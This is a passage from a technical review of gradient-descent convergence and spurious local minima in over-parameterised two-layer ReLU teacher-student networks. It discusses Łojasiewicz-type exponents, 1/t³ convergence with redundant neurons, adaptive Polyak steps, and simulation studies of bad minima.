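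The first part, r_1, is the error that would result if each group had the average neuron's weights and the teacher neuron's sign at every input. This is the first-order error of a student with exactly k neurons, so the equal-width Gram matrix applies, and E[r_1²] is at least of order (Δ³/k³)(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_k‖²).

The second part, r_2, comes from the differences in sign. It is never negative and is nonzero only in thin wedges around the teacher's hyperplanes. A cancelling perturbation changes r_2 but not r_1, so it does not show up in the Hessian.

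To show that r_2 is small, the proof uses a second test function, a constant minus one high-degree polynomial in v_i·x for each teacher neuron. Its correlation with a unit neuron is 1 − Σ_i cos^l θ_i, where l is the degree and θ_i is the angle to v_i. This is almost zero or slightly negative at the teacher neurons and positive elsewhere. It follows that

Σ_j ‖w_j‖² δ_j² ≤ C√L,

where δ_j is the angle between student neuron j and its teacher neuron. Combining this with the bound on the total mass shows that E[r_2²] is at most of order k^(5/2) L^(3/4). Since r_1 = r − r_2 is then small too, every average neuron lies within order L^(3/8) of its teacher neuron.

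**A direction with a large slope.** Finally, compare each student neuron near v_i with a target q_jv_i, where the numbers q_j divide v_i among the nearby students. The target of every distant student is zero. Up to a correction for the factor ‖w_j‖, the slope of the loss along the line from the targets to the current weights is

E[r²] + 2E[r(x) Σ_j q_j‖w_j‖ |v_i·x|],

where the sum runs over the student neurons whose sign at x differs from that of their teacher neuron v_i. The first term is 2L. In the second, r_2 contributes a nonnegative amount, because both factors are nonnegative. Only r_1 can make it negative. That contribution involves the gaps g_i, of order L^(3/8), and the squares of the angles, of order L^(2/3), so it is at most of order L^(25/24).

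For small L this is less than L, and the slope is at least L. The comparison direction has length at most of order √k, so the gradient norm is at least of order L/√k.

### The size of the region

The final comparison leaves very little room, because L^(25/24) and L differ only by a factor L^(1/24). Including the other factors, the negative term is of order k^(27/4)Δ^(-3/2)L^(25/24), so the printed threshold is of order

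Δ^36/k^162.

Ignoring the unspecified constant, this threshold is about 10^-42 for two orthogonal teacher neurons and 10^-155 for ten. Simulations that count a loss of 10^-18 as a global minimum would stop long before reaching it. The theorem establishes that a region of polynomial size exists, but its threshold isn't useful for predicting where fast progress begins in practice.

The threshold probably has to depend on k. For the plain ReLU sum with equal widths, Arjevani and Field analysed local minima whose loss falls like 0.30/k, so no threshold independent of k could work there. But k^-162 is far smaller than 1/k, so a better proof might raise the threshold considerably.

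The printed bound on the norm of the second test function also needs a correction. It includes the products between different polynomials but omits the product of each polynomial with itself, and these terms are not small. The constant C in the bound on the angles therefore gains a factor polynomial in k, 1/Δ and log(1/L). The spare factor L^(1/24) absorbs the logarithm, so the theorem still holds with a smaller threshold. Zhou and Ge later constructed a dual certificate that serves the same purpose, and its norm does not depend on L.

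### Training on fresh batches

The finite-sample version uses N new samples at every step. For failure probability p, Zhou and colleagues require N of at least order

k⁵d²/(ηε³p),

and the number of steps stays of order k/(ηε). The student's width again plays no role. A tenfold reduction in ε needs batches a thousand times larger and ten times as many steps, or 10,000 times as many samples in total.

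Batches have to be this large because the gradient can be as small as cε, and the sampling error must be even smaller at every step. But the proof also overestimates the error, because it bounds r(x) by the size of the two networks' outputs, which almost cancel near the teacher.

One can use the cancellation directly. Doubling x doubles r(x), so for Gaussian inputs E[r(x)²‖x‖²] equals 2(d + 2)L. The variance of a single sample's gradient is then of order kdL instead of k³d², and the same argument works with batches of order k³d/(ηε²p), which is linear in d, as in the equal-width theorems. Like some of those theorems, the argument covers only fresh samples, not gradient descent that reuses one data set.

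### What the weaker inequality gives up

Under the PL condition, each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. With a = 1, each further digit is guaranteed to take at most ten times as many steps as all the previous digits together, up to a constant.

The exponent a = 1 also does not guarantee that the weights converge. The bound on Σ_j ‖w_j‖²δ_j² partly constrains them, since it forces each student neuron either to line up with the teacher's directions or to shrink to zero as the loss tends to zero. But it doesn't rule out a slow, endless exchange of mass between students that share a teacher neuron.

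In return, the theorem requires no regularisation and no positive kernel. Its starting condition restricts only the value of the loss, so student neurons can be far from every teacher neuron as long as their mass is small. Zhou and colleagues also describe ways to construct such a starting point.

### A better exponent close to most minima

The last step of the proof bounds the length of the comparison direction by √k, which is loose close to a minimum, where the students are near their targets and the direction is short.

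Consider the plain ReLU sum, with a teacher whose hyperplanes are all different, near an aligned minimum w\* without zero neurons. Let α_j be the share of its teacher neuron v_i that student j has at w\*. Multiplying out the gradient gives the exact identity

∇L(w)·(w − w\*) = 2L(w) + E[r(x) Σ_j α_j|v_i·x|],

where the sum now runs over the students j for which exactly one of the student and its teacher neuron v_i is active at x. As before, only errors in the average neurons can make the last term negative. Such errors raise the loss quadratically, and tilts raise it cubically. Close enough to w\*, the negative part is therefore smaller than L, and

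∇L(w)·(w − w\*) ≥ L(w).

For a pair of students tilted to opposite sides of one teacher neuron, the left side is about 3L.

Now choose w\* to be the nearest minimum. The loss is at least a constant times ‖w − w\*‖³, so dividing by the distance gives

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ c' L(w)^(2/3).

Xu and Du proved this exponent for a single ReLU teacher neuron. The calculation extends the result to several teacher neurons, but only in a neighbourhood whose size depends on how many students share a teacher neuron and how small their shares are. The inequality ∇L(w)·(w − w\*) ≥ L(w) also implies that gradient flow never moves away from a nearby minimum of this kind, so it stays in the neighbourhood and the weights converge.

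The exponent 2/3 cannot hold throughout the region that Zhou and colleagues consider, because it includes minima with zero neurons. Suppose a surplus student neuron of small length s points away from all the teacher neurons, and the other student neurons are set to minimize the loss given that neuron. Its output is of order s², so the loss is of order s⁴. The gradient is of order s³, because it multiplies an error of order s² by ‖w_j‖ = s.

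| Remaining error in the absolute-value network | Loss | Gradient norm | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neuron off by ε | ε² | ε | 1/2 |
| Two students tilted by ε to opposite sides | ε³ | ε² | 2/3 |
| Surplus student of length s | s⁴ | s³ | 3/4 |

The best exponent for the whole region therefore lies between 3/4 and 1. The last row shows a drawback of the factor ‖w_j‖, which smooths the loss at zero but also slows the removal of unneeded student neurons.

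### Later work with several teacher neurons

No theorem published since 2021 appears to improve the exponent a = 1 for several ReLU or absolute-value teacher neurons on the whole low-loss region without regularisation. Later papers change the network, add a penalty or study a related model.

The closest extension is the local theorem of Zhou and Ge, which covers ReLU networks with trained output weights of either sign. They keep the average-neuron decomposition and add a third part for errors in the constant and linear terms. Weight decay removes cancelling pairs, because shrinking both neurons lowers the penalty without changing the output.

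The weaker inequality guarantees only a much slower rate of convergence. The step size must be at most of order λ^12/d³. Reaching a plain loss of ε requires λ of order √ε by the end, and the bound on the number of steps then grows like d³/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε for nonnegative output weights. This is only an upper bound, and nothing suggests that training is really this slow.

*Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* also allows output weights of either sign, fixed at +1 or −1, but its last stage uses an equal-width theorem, so it avoids the problem of shared teacher neurons.

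Quadratic neurons allow a complete analysis without a penalty. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023) proves that gradient flow on the population loss always reaches the global minimum when the teacher has fewer neurons than inputs, and derives tight convergence rates when the student is at least as wide as the teacher. If there are surplus student neurons, moving one out of the subspace spanned by the teacher neurons can raise the loss as slowly as the fourth power of the distance, so the gradient exponent is at least 3/4. As when the widths are equal, a quadratic student can recover the teacher's function but not its individual neurons.

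For analytic activations, Luo and colleagues use Łojasiewicz's theorem to prove that gradient flow converges to a nearby global minimum if it starts close enough to one. Their proof holds for any number of teacher neurons, but it leaves the exponent in the Łojasiewicz inequality unspecified.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyzes stochastic gradient descent for a teacher with many orthogonal neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, the student needs only as many neurons as the teacher directions it is to recover. The theorem assumes an even activation whose expansion in orthogonal polynomials has no terms of degree 1 or 2, which excludes ReLU and the absolute value. It describes when training finds each direction, not the shape of the loss around a minimum.

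The nearest parallel comes from statistics. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted a mixture of k well-separated Gaussians with a model that has more than k components. They proved that a gradient version of the standard fitting algorithm recovers the true mixture from a random start in polynomial time if the model has at least on the order of k log k components.

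Near the solution, this problem has the same two kinds of error as the teacher-student problem. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* shows that, when the weights of the fitted components add up correctly in each cluster, the square root of the loss is at least a constant times

(squared errors of the cluster means) + (spread within the clusters).

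The Hessian is flat exactly along moves that leave every cluster mean unchanged, which correspond to cancelling perturbations. Gaussian densities have no kinks, so the loss grows as the fourth power of the spread rather than the third. The paper's nearly exponential rate holds with several true components. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) applies the same mixture of ordinary and Polyak steps to an over-parameterised ReLU student, but only for a single teacher neuron.

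## How fast gradient descent converges with extra neurons

With extra neurons, the loss of a ReLU student eventually falls like 1/t³ instead of exponentially. Xu and Du proved this for a teacher with a single neuron v and a student with m ≥ 2 neurons that start from small random weights. They proved the upper bound on the loss for gradient descent and the lower bound for gradient flow. The exponent-1 inequality of Zhou and colleagues would guarantee only a 1/t rate.

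Under a 1/t³ law, reducing the loss by a factor of 1000 multiplies the total training time by ten. Under exponential decay, the same reduction adds a fixed amount of time, about 7 units for a single student neuron close to a teacher neuron of length 1.

For example, when two student neurons are tilted to opposite sides of such a teacher neuron, their tilt ε obeys dε/dt ≈ −2ε²/π. The tilt therefore approaches π/(2t), and the loss approaches π²/(6t³), or about 1.6/t³. The loss reaches 10^-6 at about t = 118 and 10^-9 at about t = 1,180.

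### Alignment, growth and the slow last phase

The proof of the upper bound divides training into three phases. In the first, the students are so short that their combined output hardly matters, and each one responds only to the teacher. If θ_i is the angle between w_i and v, and v has length 1, then

dw_i/dt ≈ (sin θ_i · w_i/‖w_i‖ + (π − θ_i) v) / 2π.

The first term lengthens the student vector and the second turns it towards v. A shorter vector turns faster, so alignment takes time proportional to the student's initial length.

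The students never align perfectly with the teacher. Let z_i be the part of w_i perpendicular to v. Integrating the equation shows that ‖z_i‖ grows by a factor π/(π − θ_i(0)) during alignment. When the input dimension is large, a random student starts at nearly 90 degrees to the teacher, so ‖z_i‖ roughly doubles. After that, z_i hardly changes while the student grows along v, so the angle between them shrinks.

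In the growth phase, all students point nearly along v, and each moves according to dw_i/dt ≈ ½(v − w_1 − … − w_m). Their sum therefore approaches v like e^(-mt/2), m times as fast as with one student. Most of this gain disappears when counted in gradient descent steps, because the largest stable step size shrinks like 1/m. *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration* (2020) also studies early acceleration with a single teacher neuron, tracking the students' combined projection onto that neuron.

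The student neurons grow at nearly equal rates, so their projections on v stay within a factor of two of one another. The difficult step is to show that their angles θ_i with v stay small during this growth. A bound on one neuron's angle depends on all the other neurons, so Xu and Du bound the sum of sin²(θ_i/2) over all of them.

In the last phase the sum is nearly right and the remaining error comes mostly from students tilted apart. Once the loss is below order m^-14 and every student's length is between 1/(4m) and 4/m, they prove that

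‖∇L‖ ≥ c L^(2/3) / m^(2/3).

The exponent 2/3 again comes from comparing each student neuron with a nearby target. Here the target is the student's share of the teacher neuron, which is proportional to the student's projection on v.

The better exponent also guarantees that the weights move only a short distance further, which exponent 1 does not. This prevents any student neuron from slowly shrinking to zero, where the curvature of the loss grows without bound. Xu and Du can therefore analyze the plain ReLU sum without the smoothing factor that Zhou and colleagues added.

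### Why random starts do not escape the slow rate

Gradient descent does converge exponentially from some initializations. If all student neurons are positive multiples of v, the loss depends only on their sum, which converges exponentially. If all student neurons are identical, they stay identical and behave like one neuron trained with a larger step size.

The lower bound has to exclude such cases. Xu and Du measure how far the students are apart sideways by

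Z = the sum of ‖z_i − z_j‖ over all pairs of students,

which is zero in both special cases. They show that the loss is at least of order Z³/m⁵ and that Z shrinks at a rate of at most a constant times Z². So Z falls no faster than 1/t, and the loss no faster than 1/t³.

The bound on the rate of Z requires that the sideways parts z_i do not all become parallel. Let κ be the largest angle between any two of them. Gradient flow increases κ whenever it is below 90 degrees, because the main force on the students subtracts nearly the same vector from every z_i. This brings the sum of the z_i toward zero and spreads them out when they point in similar directions.

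Identical students are therefore unstable, and any difference in the directions of their sideways parts grows exponentially at first. With three or more inputs, random Gaussian weights have such differences with probability 1.

Both bounds decrease as 1/t³, but their constants differ. For a unit teacher neuron, the upper bound is of order m⁴/t³ and the lower bound is of order κ⁶/(m¹⁷t³), where κ is measured at the start of training. The bounds therefore do not determine whether a student with 100 neurons converges more slowly than one with two.

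### The size of the initial weights

The theorem requires initial weight vectors of length at most order m^-4226, where m is the number of student neurons. For m = 2, this bound is about 10^-1272, ignoring the constant, so no practical run satisfies the assumption.

In Xu and Du's simulation, each initial weight had a standard deviation of 0.1, the step size was 0.05 and the teacher neuron had length 1. The loss still fell much more slowly for every m ≥ 2 they tried than for m = 1. They plotted log L divided by the logarithm of the elapsed time, and this ratio moved towards −3, the value it should tend to.

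Such a plot cannot determine the exponent precisely. If the loss is C/t³, the plotted ratio differs from −3 by log C/log t. For C = 10, this difference does not fall to 0.1 until t = 10^10. The simulation is good evidence that the slowdown does not depend on very small initial weights, but the evidence for the exact power comes from the proof.

Starting with smaller weights lowers the loss at which the slow phase begins. Suppose two students start with length s, nearly perpendicular to the teacher neuron and to each other. After alignment, each has a sideways part of about 2s. The growth phase removes the average of these parts, leaving opposite tilts of about √2·s. The loss is then about 1.2s³, or roughly 10^-9 for s = 0.001. It stays near that value until t is of order 1/s, then follows the 1/t³ curve.

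Starting with a short student doesn't slow gradient flow, because a short ReLU student grows at a constant rate even near zero. Gradient descent benefits from the short start only if its steps are small, because a single step of size η from a very short student perpendicular to the teacher creates a perpendicular component of about 0.16η, however small the initial length s.

### Smooth activations are slower still

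The exponent 2/3 comes from the kink in ReLU. For a smooth activation σ, take the teacher σ(v·x) and the student ½σ(w_1·x) + ½σ(w_2·x), and tilt the two students to v + εu and v − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. By Taylor's theorem the terms of order ε cancel, and the error is

½ε² (u·x)² σ''(v·x), up to terms of order ε⁴.

Here the error is of order ε² and spreads over all inputs. The loss averages the squared error, so it is of order ε⁴. With ReLU, the error is of order ε but occurs only in a thin wedge of inputs, so the loss is of order ε³.

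At this point the gradient can still be of order ε², because moving both students together would remove part of the error. The loss has ordinary quadratic curvature in these shared directions, so the average of the two neurons quickly settles at a displacement of order ε². The remaining gradient is along the directions that move the students oppositely. The loss there is a multiple of ε⁴, so its slope is of order ε³.

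The gradient norm is then proportional to L^(3/4), so a = 3/4. The tilt falls like t^(-1/2) and the loss like t^-2.

The error-function activation σ(z) = erf(z/√2) satisfies σ''(z) = −zσ'(z), so lengthening both students by ε²/2 along v removes all the error that moving them identically can remove. The remaining loss is ε⁴/(6√3π), about 0.031ε⁴. The tilt then shrinks as dε/dt ≈ −0.061ε³, and the loss approaches 2.0/t².

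| Loss to reach, starting from 10^-3 | One ReLU student | Two ReLU students, tilted apart | Two error-function students, tilted apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 7 | 110 | 1,400 |
| 10^-9 | 14 | 1,200 | 45,000 |
| 10^-12 | 21 | 12,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10^-18 | 35 | 1.2 million | 1.4 billion |

The entries are times under gradient flow for one teacher neuron of length 1.

Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, found the t^-2 law for students with error-function activations before Xu and Du proved their theorem. They studied stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, in the limit of large input dimension and small steps, with two orthonormal teacher neurons. They scaled the student's output by k/m relative to the teacher's so that several student neurons can copy the same teacher neuron. Earlier studies without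 this scaling had found that surplus student neurons shrink to zero.

With two student neurons, the loss fell exponentially once each had converged to a teacher neuron. With more than two, it fell exponentially at first and then as t^-2.

Richert and colleagues also derived the rate for m = 4, with two students per teacher neuron. They restricted the students to a symmetric four-parameter family and linearised the dynamics around the solution. At linear order, two of the four modes decay exponentially, and the other two, in which students that share a teacher neuron move in opposite directions, have eigenvalue zero. Expanding to third order, they found that these flat modes decay like t^(-1/2), which makes the other two decay like 1/t rather than exponentially. This matches the calculation above, where the average neuron's displacement is proportional to ε².

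Luo and colleagues found the same fourth-power growth for analytic activations and finitely many samples, so this growth does not require Gaussian averages or infinite data.

### Several teacher neurons

For several ReLU teacher neurons whose hyperplanes are all different, the exponent 2/3 still holds near an aligned minimum without zero neurons, so gradient flow that starts close enough converges at least as fast as t^-3. No theorem appears to give a matching lower bound from random starts.

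The early phases are more complicated with two teacher neurons. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two student neurons learning two teacher neurons from a small initialization. Both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the teacher neurons, as they would towards a single teacher neuron, and then separate, each turning towards a different teacher neuron. The student and teacher have the same width, so no redundant pair of student neurons remains to slow convergence.

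A power law in a loss curve can have causes other than redundant students. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, the output weight of the pth strongest teacher neuron falls off like p^(-β), and training recovers that neuron at a time proportional to p^β. Each neuron is learned in a fairly sudden step, but the steps add up to a loss that falls like t^(-(2β−1)/β), which is t^(-3/2) for β = 2. Telling the two causes apart would require checking the weights to see whether the remaining error comes from unlearned teacher neurons or from tilted students.

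### When the slowdown matters

The convergence rate often matters little for prediction. At a loss of 10^-6, the student's typical error is about 0.2% of the typical output of a unit teacher neuron, and two ReLU students reach that loss by about t = 118.

Convergence speed matters for experiments that use the final loss to recognise a global minimum. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* uses a loss threshold of 10^-18. Under gradient flow, a redundant ReLU pair would need over a million units of time to get below that threshold, so a run stopped earlier could be mistaken for one at a local minimum.

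With a fixed set of N samples, the t⁻³ law for the training loss ends at roughly t = 2N, when the tilt of two students becomes so small that typically no sample lies between their hyperplanes. After that, the training loss can fall exponentially, while the population loss stays at about 0.2/N³.

Noise in the labels also hides the slow phase, and extra student neurons can then lower the final loss. Richert and colleagues added noise of variance 0.01 to the teacher's output and trained with a fixed learning rate, so the loss levelled off above zero. It levelled off lower with four students than with two, and lower again with six, roughly in proportion to 1/m.

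Slow optimisation also does not imply poor use of data. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) used statistical mechanics to estimate the error of a typical ReLU student at a given amount of data, without following its training. For large data sets, the error is inversely proportional to the number of samples per student weight. A wider student therefore needs more samples to reach the same error, but its error falls with the same power of the sample count. Their approximation is least accurate once students have specialised, though when student and teacher have equal widths it gives the same large-data law as an earlier analysis.

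Although extra neurons slow convergence near a global minimum, they also remove some of the local minima in which an equal-width student can get stuck, as Arjevani and Field proved in 2022. The equal-width student's exponential rate applies only near the teacher, and a run stuck in one of those local minima never gets there.

### Longer steps and preconditioning

Regularisation can restore an exponential rate, but it changes the loss. Other remedies change only the algorithm. They can work because Xu and Du's lower bound applies to gradient flow, which ordinary gradient descent follows only when its steps are small.

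A constant step size has to work for two very different curvatures. When two ReLU students share a unit teacher neuron, the loss has curvature 1 in the direction that moves them together, so step sizes above 2 are unstable. The curvature is only of order ε in the direction that tilts them opposite ways, so reducing the tilt by a fixed fraction in one step requires a step size of order 1/ε.

When the lowest loss is zero, Polyak's rule sets the step size to L/‖∇L‖². For the tilted pair, this step size is π/(6ε), about 520 at ε = 0.001, and one step shrinks the tilt by a third. But the same step multiplies any error in the students' sum by about 520.

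*Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* solves this by taking many short steps before each Polyak step. The short steps bring the weights close to a surface that the paper calls the ravine. The loss grows slowly along the ravine and quadratically away from it. The Polyak step then moves the weights a long way along the ravine. With one ReLU teacher neuron and two students, the ravine consists of all pairs with w_1 + w_2 = v.

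The algorithm reaches a loss of δ in order log²(1/δ) gradient evaluations, while constant steps alone take order δ^(-1/3). The proof assumes the algorithm starts near a minimum where both student neurons have substantial length. Small random initializations lead to such minima. In an experiment with 100 inputs, the algorithm took 100 steps of size 1.5 between Polyak steps and converged nearly exponentially. Constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone were both far slower.

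*A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a test at every step. The algorithm takes a Polyak step if L/‖∇L‖^(4/3) exceeds a threshold and an ordinary step otherwise. If the loss grows like the fourth power of the distance along the ravine, this ratio stays above a positive constant there, so a large value indicates that a long step is safe.

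Davis and Drusvyatskiy's proof assumes a convex function with a single minimum, but the error-function student's loss is not convex. Its ravine curves because the average neuron shifts by ε²/2 as the students tilt. They also tested a non-convex function with the same kind of curved ravine, ½(y + z²)² + z⁴, and the algorithm came within 10^-6 of the minimum in 80 steps. For ReLU, the test would have to raise the gradient norm to the power 3/2 instead of 4/3. The loss grows like ε³ and the gradient like ε², so with the power 4/3 the ratio of the loss to the gradient term tends to zero along the ravine, and the algorithm would eventually stop taking long steps.

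Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges it in flat directions. It has worked for matrix sensing, which recovers a low-rank matrix from linear measurements by fitting a product BBᵀ. If each measurement is x·BBᵀx for a random input x, the fitted model is a student network with quadratic neurons whose weight vectors are the columns of B.

A surplus neuron of length s adds a loss of order s⁴ and a gradient of order s³, so ordinary gradient descent removes it slowly. A method reviewed in the 2024 paper on adaptive steps adds a small damping term to BᵀB and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the sum. This divides the gradient in the surplus direction by about s². The step is then proportional to s, so convergence near the solution becomes exponential.

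Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, can be analyzed similarly for ReLU. For the symmetric tilted pair, the loss is proportional to ε³ and the average neuron needs no correction, so a Newton step halves the tilt ε and divides the loss by eight. Reducing the loss from 10^-6 to 10^-18 would take about 14 steps. However, the Hessian is nearly singular along the line of minima, so a practical version needs damping, and no convergence theorem for such a method appears to cover ReLU students with several teacher neurons.

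## Simulations and landscape studies: does training reach these neighbourhoods?

The theorems on convergence near a global minimum assume that the weights are already close to one. Some algorithms construct such a starting point, but ordinary training from random weights often fails to get there. When the teacher has twelve or more neurons with orthonormal weight vectors and the student has the same number of neurons, most runs end at a bad minimum, meaning a local minimum with positive loss. Adding neurons to the student makes this much rarer but does not remove every bad minimum.

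### Starting points with a guarantee

Zhong and colleagues compute a starting point from averages of the labels, before taking any gradient steps. For a ReLU teacher with output y and Gaussian inputs,

E[y x] = ½ Σ_j v_j and E[y (xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ_j ‖v_j‖ v̄_j v̄_jᵀ,

where v̄_j is the direction of v_j. The columns of the second average span the same k-dimensional space as the teacher neurons, which reduces the problem from d dimensions to k. This average may not identify the neurons themselves. With an orthonormal teacher, it stays the same if the neurons rotate within their space.

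Higher-order averages of the same kind supply the missing information. The third-order average vanishes for ReLU because ReLU is a linear function plus an even one. The fourth-order average is a tensor, an array with four indices, and equals a weighted sum of fourth powers of the v̄_j. If the teacher neurons are linearly independent, this sum determines their directions up to sign, and a tensor decomposition recovers them. The first average then determines the signs. The number of samples needed to get within the radius of the local theorem is linear in d and polynomial in k and the condition number κ.

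This method does much of the learning by placing one student neuron near each teacher neuron, so gradient descent only refines the estimate. The method also requires knowing the input distribution and the number of teacher neurons.

Zhou and colleagues give two simpler schemes for students with extra neurons. The first draws the students' directions at random and fits their lengths by least squares. To get below the loss threshold L_0 of their local theorem with failure probability p, it needs on the order of

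(k/√L_0)^d · k log(1/p)

student neurons when the teacher neurons have length 1. The second scheme first estimates the space spanned by the teacher neurons and draws directions only inside it, which replaces the exponent d with k.

As in Chizat's global theorem, the exponential widths come from covering a sphere with random directions. If the teacher neurons are well separated, polynomial width is enough for the first scheme when d is fixed, and for the second when k grows no faster than log d/log log d. Even these widths are impractical. For two orthogonal teacher neurons, the printed threshold is about 10^-42, so the second scheme would need about 10^42 student neurons, ignoring constants.

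### Random starts at equal widths

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent on the population loss with orthonormal teachers and d = k. They tried every combination of k and m up to 20 with m ≥ k, with 1,000 random starts for each. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a bad minimum:

| Teacher neurons k | m = k | m = k + 1 |
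|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

At k = m = 20 the share was 94%. With two or more extra neurons, they found no bad minima.

A run that stops making progress could be on a plateau instead of at a minimum, so Safran and Shamir proved that the minima exist. At the end point of a run, let ε be the gradient norm, μ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. A move of length t then changes the loss by at least

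−εt + μt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at a distance of about 2ε/μ in every direction. The loss on that sphere is therefore higher than at its centre, so the sphere must contain a local minimum. They checked the inequalities with exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors, and used a further bound to show that the loss at the minimum is positive. They extended the result to d > k by adding zero coordinates. It also holds with high probability for random Gaussian teachers in high dimension, whose neurons are nearly orthogonal.

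In the smallest example, with k = m = 6, five student neurons lie near teacher neurons 2 to 6, but each also has a component of 0.31 along teacher neuron 1. The sixth points away from teacher neuron 1, with a component of −0.60. These components sum to 0.94, close to the correct value of 1, so the network's linear part is nearly right although no student neuron matches teacher neuron 1. The loss is 0.025. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.0047, about one-nineteenth of its value at the teacher's weights.

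### How splitting a neuron creates a way out

Safran and colleagues explained why an extra neuron helps. Splitting student neuron w_i at a bad minimum into αw_i and (1 − α)w_i, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradients also stay the same, because a neuron's gradient depends on its direction and the network's error, but not on its length. The wider network is therefore at a critical point too.

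Now move the two copies by u and −u. As with parallel students near a global minimum, the curvature along this movement comes only from the Hessian's σ'' term:

u·S_i u / (α(1 − α)), where S_i = E[r(x) σ''(w_i·x) xxᵀ].

The matrix S_i averages the error over the hyperplane where neuron i switches on. If S_i has a negative eigenvalue, splitting neuron i turns the minimum into a saddle. In the example with six neurons, splitting the student that points away from teacher neuron 1 into equal halves creates a direction with curvature of −0.11 or lower per unit length. This is much larger in magnitude than the smallest positive curvature at the original minimum.

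Safran and colleagues proved that such a neuron exists at every bad minimum if the teacher is orthonormal, the student has at most k neurons, and the students' lengths satisfy

‖w_1‖ + … + ‖w_m‖ ≤ k.

A short calculation shows the role of this condition. The trace of S_i is a positive multiple of

Σ_{j≠i} ‖w_j‖ sin∠(w_i, w_j) − Σ_j sin∠(w_i, v_j).

The second sum is at least k − 1, because the squared cosines between w_i and the orthonormal teacher neurons add up to at most 1. If every student has norm less than 1, the first sum is less than k − 1, since there are at most k − 1 other students. Otherwise, let w_i be the longest student. By the norm condition, the first sum is then at most k − ‖w_i‖, which is at most k − 1. The trace is therefore negative for some student unless the students coincide with the teacher neurons up to sign, and the only such critical points are the global minima.

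Safran and colleagues could not prove that every bad minimum satisfies the norm condition. Their general bound on the total length is km. A much tighter bound follows from the fact that scaling all the student's weights scales its output. At a critical point the derivative along this scaling is zero, so

E[student(x)²] = E[student(x) teacher(x)],

and the student's mean squared output cannot exceed the teacher's. Since the student's average output is its total length divided by √(2π), the total length is at most √(k² + (π − 1)k), which is less than k + 1.1. Any violation of the norm condition is therefore small.

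They also tested the condition numerically. For each k = m from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary random starts and from another 100 starts with a total length of about 2k². Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, usually with a total length slightly below k. At every bad minimum, S_i had a negative eigenvalue for every student i, so splitting any student would create a saddle.

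The theorem applies only to the points that splitting produces. A wider network can have bad minima that do not come from a narrower one. Safran and Shamir found an example with k = 8 and m = 9 in which seven student neurons lie near teacher neurons and the other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron.

### Bad minima that remain with extra neurons

Arjevani and Field's *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) uses symmetry to prove that adding a few neurons turns several infinite families of bad minima into saddles. One extra neuron is enough for the family in which all student neurons play the same role, but two are needed for other families.

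*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* tracks how the families change as the student grows. For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products among student neurons and between student and teacher neurons. Gradient flow therefore gives a closed set of equations for these inner products, and the form of the equations does not depend on d. The paper simplifies them further by assuming that all student neurons pointing against teacher neurons behave alike, and that all other student neurons behave alike. The solutions form families with distinct loss values, which match the losses at which simulated runs stop.

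The paper solved the equations from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 orthonormal neurons:

| End point | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One student pointing against a teacher neuron | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Two such students | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three such students | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four such students | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

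One extra neuron removes all minima with a single reversed student, but minima with more reversed students persist. The paper interprets the remaining minima as new structures that involve the extra neurons, rather than old minima with an inactive neuron added. In a separate test that supports this reading, training returned to an equal-width bad minimum after all the weights were slightly perturbed, but moved away from it if an inactive neuron had been added first.

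About 36 of the 10,000 runs with two extra neurons ended at bad minima. None of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs at the same widths did. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because zero failures in 1,000 runs rules out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the two studies drew their initial weights from different distributions. With one extra neuron, the failure rate also stayed at or below 0.3% up to k = 12, then rose to 49% at k = 19. The absence of failures with two extra neurons up to k = 18 is therefore little evidence that training also succeeds for much wider teachers.

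The success rate is also uncertain. In the same 2026 paper, a comparison of optimisers gives 77.5% for gradient descent at m = 19, instead of 99.63%. Training the output weights as well gives 99.48%. The two tables agree better at m = 17, where both give 13%, and at m = 18, where they give 59% and 64%.

Simulations of this kind can show that a substantial share of runs from a given starting distribution end at bad minima, but not that a landscape has no bad minima, since a minimum may attract too few runs to appear in the sample.

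### A teacher for which no width is enough

For some teachers, bad minima remain however wide the student is. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, construct such a teacher with two inputs and three neurons of length 1, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The loss has a bad minimum for every student width m ≥ 3.

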